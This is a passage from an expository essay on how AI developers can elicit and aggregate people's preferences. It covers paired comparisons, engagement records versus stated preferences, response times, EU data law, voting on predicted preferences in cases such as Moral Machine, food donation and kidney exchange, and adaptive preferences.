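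This seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues' claim that one comparison per person can't identify the reply with the highest total welfare. But Ge and colleagues assume that everybody's list of weights has the same overall length. That fixes how much each person cares in total, so the developer has to learn only what each person cares about. Like rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1, this treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. The result depends on this assumption, which the developer can't test with comparisons.

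Even with that assumption, one comparison per person isn't enough to determine how much people's weights vary. If half the population has the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison ends in a tie, whatever the weights are. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify what share of people has each set of weights.

The proof divides facts about the distribution into two kinds. Some, such as the average weight on warmth, change sign if everyone's preferences reverse, and single answers are enough to recover them. Others, such as the average squared weight on warmth, stay the same. These can all be built from products of two quantities that change sign, as the squared weight is the weight on warmth multiplied by itself. To average such a product over the population, the developer needs information about both quantities from the same person, and a second answer provides it.

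These results describe what a developer could learn from unlimited data. A real survey can't ask about every combination of features, and recovering the full distribution from two answers per person takes more people than estimating the average. But Halpern and colleagues cite a result that asking people for their favourite of three replies can also identify the distribution under suitable conditions, and they note that the time people take to answer can carry information about how strong their preferences are.

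Ge and colleagues show that a single question can also be enough if it asks whether someone strongly prefers one reply. In the example above, none of the indifferent people would say they strongly prefer the blunt reply, but half of the divided population might. This works only if "strongly" means the same gap in utility for everyone, which again requires comparing utility between people.

Recording which answers came from the same person helps only if the developer uses a rule that takes those links into account. In the earlier case where every comparison looked like a coin toss, about 31 percent of people would choose a in two separate comparisons, if each person's answers are independent given her utilities. For any other option, the figure would be 25 percent when neither opponent is a. A rule that used this difference could identify a. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count,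 maximal lotteries and many similar rules gain nothing in the worst case from extra answers per person, because they use only the totals.

A developer can also use facts about the people who answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that chatbots with user accounts can give different replies to different people. Suppose half the users value only reply y and half value only z. Any policy that treats everyone the same gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

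Their method trains one policy that meets Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for every group on a list at once, even if people belong to several groups. In a test that simulated one comparison per person using people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. The gain depends on the groups being related to people's tastes, and the system has to know each user's groups when it trains and when it replies.

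A developer can link each evaluator's answers using a random code, without recording the person's name, age or religion. With linked answers, the developer could use rules that limit inequality, guarantee each person a minimum or check whether an even vote hides a divided population. None of these rules can be applied reliably to anonymous totals. A long enough list of someone's choices may still reveal who they are or what they believe, but two answers per person are enough to distinguish indifference from division, so the developer can learn a good deal before that risk becomes serious.

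## Recorded behaviour and personal data

Companies can also try to learn what people want without asking them. A recommendation feed records what each user opens, how long they watch and when they leave, and a labelling site can time how long an evaluator takes to choose between two replies. These records cover far more people than surveys do. But a record of behaviour may not show what someone prefers at all, which is a more basic problem than Gabriel's objection that people can prefer harmful things.

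### From a click to a preference

Suppose Lena spends ten minutes on a video service watching a clip about a plane crash. To conclude that she wants more clips like it, the service has to make three assumptions.

- **She chose deliberately.** The clip may have started by itself while she was cooking, or she may have found it hard to look away from something she didn't enjoy.
- **She knew the options.** She could choose only from what was on her screen. If she would rather have watched a documentary that the service never showed her, the record contains no trace of it.
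- **Nobody steered her.** People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a page. Even explicit ratings aren't immune: *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites work by Adomavicius and colleagues showing that a displayed prediction of someone's rating influences the rating she then gives.

Lena clicks before she has seen the clip, so her click is a response to its title and picture. Her viewing time reflects the clip itself, but it may measure how hard the clip is to stop watching. Even if all the assumptions hold, the record shows only what she wanted for herself that evening, not what she thinks the service should recommend to everybody.

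The service could instead ask her to predict how much she will like something. The film site MovieLens asks users how much they expect to like a film they haven't seen, and *You Know What You Will Like* reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. If so, asking gives the system information that its records don't contain.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

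*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

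Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets among them 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

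The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said she wanted most. It was less angry and partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards her opponents was about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Someone who thinks contempt for other people shouldn't count would therefore still need a filter, even after replacing clicks with stated preferences.

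This third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per user, so it can't show what would happen if people chose from everything on the site. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Later studies found similar gaps. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people chose which values their feeds should promote, the new order of posts had no correlation with the old one.

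These results show that the feeds differ, but not that people are happier with the ones they design. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested this by interviewing people about what they wanted. Of the participants, 48 percent preferred the feed based on their interview, 29 percent preferred a baseline feed and 23 percent had no preference. Among people who specified their preferences manually in a structured format, 33 percent preferred the resulting feed and 28 percent preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit of asking people what they want seems to depend a good deal on the method used.

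### Impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that cares only about its users' welfare could still harm them by relying on engagement. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

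In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit the site, and it gets value from each post until the user has had enough. But whenever a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically goes on to the next one. If each post has probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive side, the user sees an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) extra posts after having had enough.

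Suppose a post is worth 1.4 to her while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere. She then gains 0.4 from each post she wants and loses 1 on each post after that.

| Content | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Holds her interest for longer (*p* = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop (*p* = 1/2) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
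| Even harder to stop (*p* = 2/3) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The company observes session length but not net benefit, so the two middle rows look like the same improvement to the company, although one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. If the company then maximises session length by making posts harder to stop viewing, it ends up in the last row, where she gains nothing from visiting. If it goes any further, she stops visiting, and her engagement falls from its peak to zero without warning.

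In this model, something that is hard to put down can still be good for people. A gripping series may be both more tempting and more worthwhile than a dull one, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and welfare can then rise together up to a point. To find that point, the company needs evidence besides session length.

A system could look at whether people come back instead of how long they stay, since the considered side controls visits. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes a similar division for individual recommendations, in which the considered side decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive side decides for how long. On that assumption, clicks would be better evidence than viewing time. This seems to overrate clicks, because a sensational headline can appeal to impulse as easily as an endless video can.

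Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the preferences of a person's considered side as her real ones. This is a moral assumption, and it isn't always right. Someone may say she wants more news because she feels she ought to, but then enjoy spending the evening watching cat videos.

### How long people take to answer

Response time could help to show how strongly a person prefers one reply to another, which the choice alone does not reveal. People usually take longer to choose between options they like almost equally. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a standard account of this called the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence that drifts towards the better option and produces a choice when it reaches a threshold on either side. The drift is faster when the gap in value between the options is larger.

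If *r* is the gap and both thresholds are 1 unit away, the person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ʳ) and takes an average time of tanh(*r*)/*r*, or 1 if the options are tied.

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average deciding time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choice probabilities follow the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so they barely change between the last two rows, but the deciding time halves. Deciding time could therefore distinguish the two populations in the last section that both chose reply y 54.1 percent of the time. If everyone is equally cautious, people who choose y and people who choose z take equally long in the first population. In the second, those who choose z take about 12 percent less time on average than those who choose y, because they include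 the small group that strongly prefers z.

Simple experiments provide some evidence that response times reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, offered 61 people a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. The 44 refusals alone show only that these people were all fairly averse to losses. But those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). In another experiment, decisions that people later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. *Time will tell* (2018) shows theoretically that response times can reveal what people prefer even when their choices are noisy, as long as stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

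A correlation of 0.43 is useful to a researcher but allows large errors about any one person. Slow readers take longer whatever they prefer, and long or technical replies slow everyone down. A tired evaluator may slow down because she can't concentrate, or speed up because she wants to finish. A rule that compared raw times between people would give more weight to fast readers, who may be younger or more fluent in the language.

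Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to avoid this by comparing each evaluator's response times only with that evaluator's other times. The method worked well in simulations. But response time was not a useful signal when they applied the method to real judgments of chatbot replies by 227 crowdworkers and also grouped the comparisons by length. They suggest this may be because the workers also had to explain and classify their choices, which added to the recorded times.

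Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, raising accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points. But a measure based on agreement doesn't show how strongly each person feels, which matters when three people mildly prefer one reply and a fourth finds it deeply offensive.

This use of time also conflicts with the earlier concern about impulsive clicks. A quick choice may show a strong preference or a lack of thought, and these call for opposite treatment. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, examined two sets of decisions in which one type of choice could have seemed intuitive because people made it faster. Once they controlled for strength of preference, neither type was systematically faster. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that the faster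 of two responses may still be slow enough to be deliberate. A developer therefore can't tell from speed alone which quick choices to trust.

### Signals that nobody offered as a vote

A company may have no right to use a signal, even an accurate one. Someone who answers a survey about a chatbot knows she is giving an opinion and can decide what to include. But a teacher preparing a lesson may pause over an article about an extremist group without endorsing anything. If a company counts her pause as support for showing such articles, she will probably never find out, so she can't explain the mistake.

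Response times raise this concern even when people have answered a question. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that response times could be useful when social pressure leads people to give answers that contradict their real preferences. But suppose an employee says she is happy to work with a colleague of another religion, and is slow to say so. An employer who interprets the delay as reluctance is using something she chose not to express. Or she may have hesitated only because she disliked the question.

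People may also change their behaviour once they know that it counts. In an experiment with a music player, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that people engaged more if they believed their behaviour would affect their later recommendations. This resembles the strategic voting that affects surveys, but it takes more effort. Someone who wants to influence a system that records her behaviour all day has to keep considering how her reading will look, rather than think about her answers for a few minutes.

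The main reply is that surveys also have serious faults. People exaggerate their interest in worthy things, get bored halfway through and forget what they did last week. Many never respond, and for a parent with two jobs, behaviour may be the only evidence of what she wants. If a developer ignored that behaviour, the result would depend entirely on people with the time and confidence to fill in forms.

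This is a good argument for using behaviour as evidence, but behavioural records leave out stakeholders who don't use the product. They also give heavy users more influence. Someone who opens 200 posts a day produces 40 times as many data points as someone who opens five. The developer could fix this second problem by giving each user the same total weight.

The case for using records of people's behaviour is strongest when the records affect only a person's own feed and that person can see and override what the system has inferred. The case is much weaker when the records help set a policy for everyone, though a developer could still use them to decide whom to consult and what to ask. For example, if many users abandon a chatbot after it refuses a medical question, the developer could ask some of them why they left instead of counting each departure as a vote against refusals.

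### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with such records. Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A video service that records viewing times to fix faulty streams can't assume it may also use them to train a chatbot. Article 6 requires it to consider, among other things, how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned. The rule on later use is more lenient towards research and statistics, if there are suitable safeguards.

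Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin and trade union membership, and data about health and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as a spouse's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. A record of which political videos a person finishes could well fall under the same rule.

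Many of the answers that developers collect on purpose, such as views on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, may also reveal political or philosophical beliefs. A developer might link each evaluator's answers with a random code instead of a name. This makes the data safer, but the GDPR still applies if the developer can trace the code back to a person.

The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. This may not help the teacher much, because the record that she paused over the article is accurate, even though the conclusion that she wants to see more like it is wrong.

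Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict her preferences or behaviour.

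This lets users opt out of the inference from behaviour, but platforms don't have to make it the default. Opting out also doesn't guarantee a feed closer to what people want. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, users rated the chronological tweets slightly lower overall than the engagement-ranked ones.

### Collecting attributes to check who is represented

Privacy can conflict with fair representation. A developer has to know evaluators' religion or politics to check whether the group includes enough religious people, or enough people from each side of politics, and to reweight their answers. Article 9 protects these facts most strictly.

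A developer can ask for explicit consent, but people who have reason to fear discrimination may refuse more often. Suppose 10 percent of the population belongs to a religious minority, and so do 100 of the developer's 1,000 evaluators. Half of these 100 decline to state their religion, while everyone else answers. The minority then makes up only 50 of the 950 recorded answers, or 5.3 percent. If the developer reweights the people who answered to correct this apparent shortfall, and gives those who didn't a weight of 1, the minority ends up with 14.5 percent of the total weight, even though its share of the original sample already matched its share of the population.

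Guessing people's religion from what they read would avoid the missing answers, but it would be worse for privacy because it would infer the religion of people who had declined to give it. It would be better for a separate organisation to hold the attributes and report only group totals to the developer. She could then check representation without learning any individual's religion, though the evaluators would still have to trust the organisation. Each total would also have to cover enough people, because if all three members of a group gave the same answer, the total would reveal what each of them said. The smallest minorities are therefore the hardest to check without exposing someone.

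## Decisions based on predicted preferences

Surveys and behavioural records cover only the cases people have already faced. To decide a new case without asking anyone, a developer can predict how each person would answer and count the predictions as votes. Researchers call this virtual democracy. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe it in three steps:

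1. Collect each person's answers to example cases.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences that also covers cases she has never seen.
3. When a new case arises, use the models to predict everyone's ranking of the options, and apply a voting rule to the predictions.

Suppose Maya has compared many pairs of charities that could receive a food donation. The model that best fits her answers subtracts 1 point for every mile the food has to travel and adds half a point for every week since the charity last received a donation. A charity 6 miles away that has waited 10 weeks scores −1, and one 2 miles away that has waited 1 week scores −1.5. The system therefore counts Maya as preferring the first charity, although nobody has asked her about either. Her actual opinion of this donation lies outside the informational basis, so the result would stay the same even if she changed her mind about it.

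### Cars, food and kidneys

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars, using data from the Moral Machine website. Visitors to the site choose which of two groups should die when a car with failed brakes must kill one of them. The groups differ in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many members of each type they include, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. The data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

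Noothigattu and colleagues fitted 23 weights to each person's choices, one for each feature of an option. A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so they averaged the weights into one summary model. In an emergency, the car would choose the option that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers prove that, if a voting rule is applied to the summary model's predictions, this option wins or ties under any anonymous and neutral rule in which rising in someone's ranking never hurts an option.

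The voting rule then hardly matters, but only because the averaging has already done most of the aggregation. Choosing the highest average score is the same as choosing the highest sum of utilities, so people who choose more consistently tend to have more influence, as with Wojtowicz and colleagues' method.

The summary model chose the same winner as a Borda count of the individual models' votes in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't check whether the individual models are right, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases. Each model has 23 weights, but a typical person gave only 14 answers, so many sets of weights would fit those answers equally well. In a simulation with ten features and five options, the models led to the right winner 84.3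 percent of the time with 30 answers per person and 92.4 percent with 100.

Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Data about other people can then fill gaps in one person's answers, though this may also pull the predictions for unusual people towards the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system only for cases where every technical and legal way of settling the matter had failed. They also questioned whether a victim's gender or profession should count. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the change in the data's purpose, citing Edmond Awad, one of the website's researchers, as saying that the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the same data to test other voting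 rules, with one model per country as the voters. It warns that its results don't show that such models are fit for real use.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dealt with a more routine problem. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has to decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each donation of food. The voters, a few dozen donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of recipient organisations, each compared roughly 100 pairs of recipients, described by seven features such as distance and the time since the last donation. The resulting models predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly.

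Kahng and colleagues explain that the system ranks recipients by Borda count and shows the recommended recipient's average position in each stakeholder group's predicted rankings. The stakeholders decided how much weight each group should have. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The process also made the distribution of food fairer and helped identify inconsistencies in the organisation's decisions. But the people who eat the food had no models of their own, so their interests counted only through the organisations that serve them.

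*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used predicted preferences only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie.

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients should and should not affect priority. Age had the most support, with 80 people for using it and 10 against, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health problems related to behaviour came second and general health third. Another 289 workers then compared eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and whether they had had skin cancer. In comparisons that included a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, they chose her 94 percent of the time. They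 chose a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6.4 percent of the time.

Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model and simulated five years of exchanges. With or without the scores, about 62 percent of patients found a match. But when the scores were used, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the effect fell on patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores, which ran from 1 down to 0.003, with equally spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993 made very little difference to the results.

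This study fitted one set of scores to all participants' answers, so it predicted a random participant's choice instead of holding a vote among individuals. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addressed differences between people's preferences, using data from the same research group.

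### When predictions are worse for a minority

A predictor can be right about most people and still reverse the result. Suppose 100 people choose between x and y. All 40 members of a minority favour y, while 45 of the other 60 people favour x and 15 favour y. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90 percent of the majority but only 60 percent of the minority, perhaps because its training data contained few minority members.

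| Group | Actual votes for x | Actual votes for y | Accuracy | Predicted votes for x | Predicted votes for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60) | 45 | 15 | 90% | 42 | 18 |
| Minority (40) | 0 | 40 | 60% | 16 | 24 |
| Total (100) | 45 | 55 | 78% | 58 | 42 |

In reality y wins by 55 to 45, but the predicted result is a win for x by 58 to 42. Errors about the majority partly cancel, because some favour x and others favour y, but all 16 errors about the minority favour x.

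Now suppose the predictor has the same overall accuracy but is right 78 percent of the time about everyone. The expected result is then 52.8 to 47.2 for y. Errors that are equally likely for everyone shrink the expected margin without reversing it, as long as the predictor does better than a coin toss. With only 100 people, x would still win by chance about one time in five. With 10,000 people in the same proportions and independent errors, x would almost never win. When accuracy differs between the groups, adding people only makes the wrong result more certain.

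A developer who knew the predictor's accuracy for each group could correct the totals. The predictor assigns 60 percent of the minority to y, which is what 60 percent accuracy would produce if all of them favoured y. But to measure accuracy, she needs real answers from enough people in each group and must know who belongs to each, which may require collecting specially protected data. The correction also multiplies chance variation in the minority's predicted votes by five. Asking more members of the minority directly might be simpler.

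### Random errors and the Borda count

Some voting rules are less affected by random prediction errors than others. Kahng and colleagues assume that each person has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking varies randomly around it. In their model, each pair of options that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by the same factor. They prove that if one option's average Borda score on the true rankings is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

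Rules that follow head-to-head majorities, such as ranked pairs and Copeland's rule, have no such guarantee. Suppose there are ten options. Of 100 people, 55 rank A first and B second, while 45 rank B first and A last, so A beats B by 55 to 45. Predictors easily confuse adjacent options in a ranking but seldom confuse the top with the bottom. If the predictor swaps A and B for 11 of the 55 people and none of the 45, B beats A by 56 to 44 in the predicted rankings.

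The Borda count gives the same order with or without these errors, because B leads by 845 points to 495 on the true rankings. Kahng and colleagues' theorem shows that the Borda count usually gives the result it would have given with perfect information, but not that this result is right. Someone who thinks A should win because most people prefer it has little reason to be reassured by the Borda count's stability.

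The theorem also assumes equal noise for every voter, so it doesn't apply when a predictor is less accurate for a minority. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, and it also elects x in the 100-person example.

### Predicting ratings from people's features

Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar method for training chatbots. The developer trains a model to predict an evaluator's rating of a reply from the prompt, the reply and a list of the evaluator's features. A language model could first convert comments, rankings and other feedback into ratings. The developer then builds a large sample of feature lists that matches the stakeholder population, predicts a rating for each list, and combines the ratings with a rule she explicitly chooses. The combined rating replaces the usual reward in reinforcement learning.

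If the developer leaves out the evaluators' features, the predictor becomes an ordinary reward model. Including them separates predicting preferences from aggregating them, so she can give under-sampled groups their proper weight and switch from summing the predicted preferences to taking their median, all without collecting new data. Another version, which needs no reinforcement learning, generates many candidate replies to each prompt and returns the one that wins a simulated vote.

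The main weakness is that people with the same features often disagree. Suppose the predictor in the 100-person example uses only each person's group, and assigns everyone the group's most common view. It is right about all 40 people in the minority and 45 of the 60 in the majority, so its accuracy is 85 percent. But it predicts 60 to 40 for x, because it counts the 15 people in the majority who favour y as favouring x.

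Predicting probabilities would correct this total, since 60 people with a 25 percent chance each of favouring y add up to 15 votes. Similarly, average ratings are enough for a rule that adds ratings together, but not for one that guarantees everyone a minimum.

### Language models as stand-ins

Developers can also give a language model information about a person and ask it to predict her answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe several attempts. Fish and colleagues (2023) used people's survey answers to predict which new statements they would prefer, and the predictions were significantly associated with people's real ratings. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group might agree on. In their study, prompting a language model to predict people's rankings worked less well than using a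 reward model with data from each participant. Such personalised models are hard to extend to large populations, and the study's groups had about five members.

Park and colleagues (2024) instead gave language models the transcript of a long interview with each person. Revel and Pénigaud give the models' accuracy as 85 percent, which is relative to how accurately people reproduced their own survey answers two weeks later. Models that received only demographic information gave more racially and ideologically biased results.

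This is a good reason not to treat a list of someone's age, race and politics as a substitute for her. But the hours-long interview that improves the predictions also reveals much more about her private life. High average accuracy isn't enough, as the 100-person example shows. Anyone who wants to use a language model as a stand-in should measure its accuracy separately for each group and check which option its errors favour.

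### Which of a person's answers should a model predict?

Park and colleagues needed a relative measure because people don't always repeat their own answers. Conitzer and colleagues cite McElfresh and colleagues (2021), who found that people became indecisive when asked for morally significant judgments about kidney allocation. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that Moral Machine users may have answered inconsistently because they knew too little or hadn't thought for long enough.

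If someone chooses the younger of two patients on 80 percent of occasions, and no information available to the model explains the other 20 percent, the model can't predict her answer more than 80 percent of the time. Inconsistency also makes it unclear what counts as a correct prediction. If 60 people choose x on 70 percent of occasions and 40 people always choose y, then y wins by 58 votes to 42 on a typical day. But a model that predicts each person's usual answer would show x winning by 60 to 40.

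A vote on one day can depend on passing moods, while counting people's usual answers treats those who waver the same as those who are certain. A developer who asks each question only once can't tell how much the two results differ. She could repeat some questions on another day and consult people again about the cases where they waver.

She could also try to predict what people would say after careful thought. Conitzer and colleagues doubt whether such "true" values always exist, and they warn that someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. An error about what someone would think under ideal conditions may never show up, unlike an error in predicting tomorrow's answer, which will show up tomorrow, so this target is much easier to abuse.

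### Should predicted votes be binding?

Whether a predicted vote counts as participation depends on what the person did to produce it. The stakeholders in the food-donation project answered questions so that their votes could be predicted, and they helped to decide the groups' weights. They took part in making a policy, though not in each decision under it. But if a system infers someone's vote from her age and postcode, she hasn't participated, even if the prediction is correct, and she may not know that the vote took place. A real voter can also study the case, listen to other people and then vote against her earlier views.

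Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no will independent of the procedures used to express it, so there is no fixed answer for an AI system to discover. They would use AI-generated accounts of public opinion as a "compass" to help people find common ground and reconsider their views, but not to make binding decisions.

One of their reasons is that voters can understand "one person, one vote" but can't check whether a language model has treated everyone's contribution equally. Another is that nobody can hold a language model morally responsible for a decision. They also worry that people will defer to a system they believe knows better, and so give up governing themselves.

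The objection about transparency is strong against a language model that reads thousands of comments and produces a conclusion. It is weaker against the food-donation system, which uses a simple voting rule and shows why it recommends a recipient. The organisation can also take responsibility for the decision, as it would if an employee had followed a written policy. But these points only partly answer the objection, since a stakeholder who disagrees with her model's vote needs some way to change it.

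Freedman and colleagues give three reasons for leaving some moral decisions to computers. There may be no time to ask a person, as in a car crash. Each decision may be too small to ask a person about, even though the decisions matter a great deal together, as with online adverts. Or the decision may be part of a calculation that people can't do, such as finding the best set of kidney swaps. People usually don't get to vote on each decision in such cases. Kidney exchanges, for example, often use priority weights that a committee has chosen in an ad hoc and opaque way, and using predicted preferences could be fairer.

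People can't vote during a car crash, which is a good argument for automating the decision but not always for predicting their votes. They can vote beforehand on a general rule, such as one that ignores the victims' gender. The averaged Moral Machine model is also a general rule fixed in advance, but none of the 1.3 million people whose preferences it averages had a chance to approve or reject it as a whole.

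Predicted votes have a clearer advantage when decisions are frequent, varied and individually minor. In food donation, for example, stakeholders don't have time to rank hundreds of charities for every donation, and a short rule might ignore much of what they care about. Treating the predicted vote as binding seems reasonable here if people have agreed to it and can correct the models of their own preferences, and if staff can overrule a recommendation. The organisation should also occasionally hold real votes on some cases to check that the predictions still match how people vote. A city deciding whether to close a hospital has time to ask people what they want, and should do so even if it can predict their answers.

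## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

A city that asks people what they want, instead of predicting it, may find that they have changed their minds since it last asked. Somebody then has to decide which answer to use. Whether the latest answer should take priority depends on why the person changed her mind.

Suppose Ines used to want to be a doctor and no longer does. There are at least six possible explanations.

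| Kind of change | What happened to Ines | Does her later preference have a better claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | She found out that the training takes ten years | Yes, if this is true and she hadn't allowed for it |
| Discovering a taste | She volunteered on a hospital ward and hated it | Yes, unless the ward was untypical |
| Reflection | She realised that she had mainly wanted to please her parents | Usually, though people can also talk themselves into things |
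| Drift | Her interest faded over several years | It isn't better informed, but it is what she wants now |
| Adaptation to deprivation | She couldn't afford the fees and came to think medicine was dull | No, if she would want it again once she could afford it |
| Influence by others | A careers chatbot talked her out of it | It depends on how the chatbot did it |

A careers service that records only that Ines has stopped looking up medical schools would see the same thing in all six cases.

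Later preferences can also be worse guides when nobody has interfered. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form. People often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then choose the smaller one when it is about to arrive, although they have learned nothing new about either. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. A chatbot that suggests a default could therefore help create the preference it later records.

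### Adaptive preferences

The philosopher Jon Elster analysed how preferences adapt in 1983, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a rule counts only preferences, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's concept describes a process and makes no assumption about what is good for anyone. The fox adjusts unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's desires, as when someone losing her sight sets out to care more about music. He also thought adaptations tend to reverse when options change. If Ines wants to study medicine again as soon as someone offers her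 a scholarship, her indifference was probably an adaptation.

Sen is concerned with welfare. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may lower their expectations, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Suppose a charity can pipe clean water to one of two villages of equal size. In one village, nobody has ever had clean water, and people say on average that it would improve their lives by 2 points out of 10. In the other, the pipe broke last year, and the average answer is 7. A rule that adds up these answers sends the water to the village with the broken pipe, even if dirty water makes people equally ill in both.

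Nussbaum (2001), in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, applies the idea to women's options. She proposes a list of capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be. She acknowledges that the list includes many things that women over the ages haven't wanted for themselves, and some that many women still don't pursue.

To apply Elster's account, a designer has to know how a preference formed. To apply Sen's or Nussbaum's, she needs some measure of how people are doing, such as their health or schooling, that doesn't depend on what they say they want.

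### Is it paternalistic to discount them?

Discounting adaptive preferences would be a form of preference laundering and would mostly affect people who already have little power. Critics call this paternalism, as the IEA, a British free-market think tank, does in the title of its commentary *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises a similar concern about theories that count desires only if they pass strict tests. The stricter the tests, the more often a policy can override what people actually want.

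Adapting can also be sensible. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. Someone who can no longer climb mountains and has come to love gardening knows what she wants, and an official who ignored her request for a garden would insult her.

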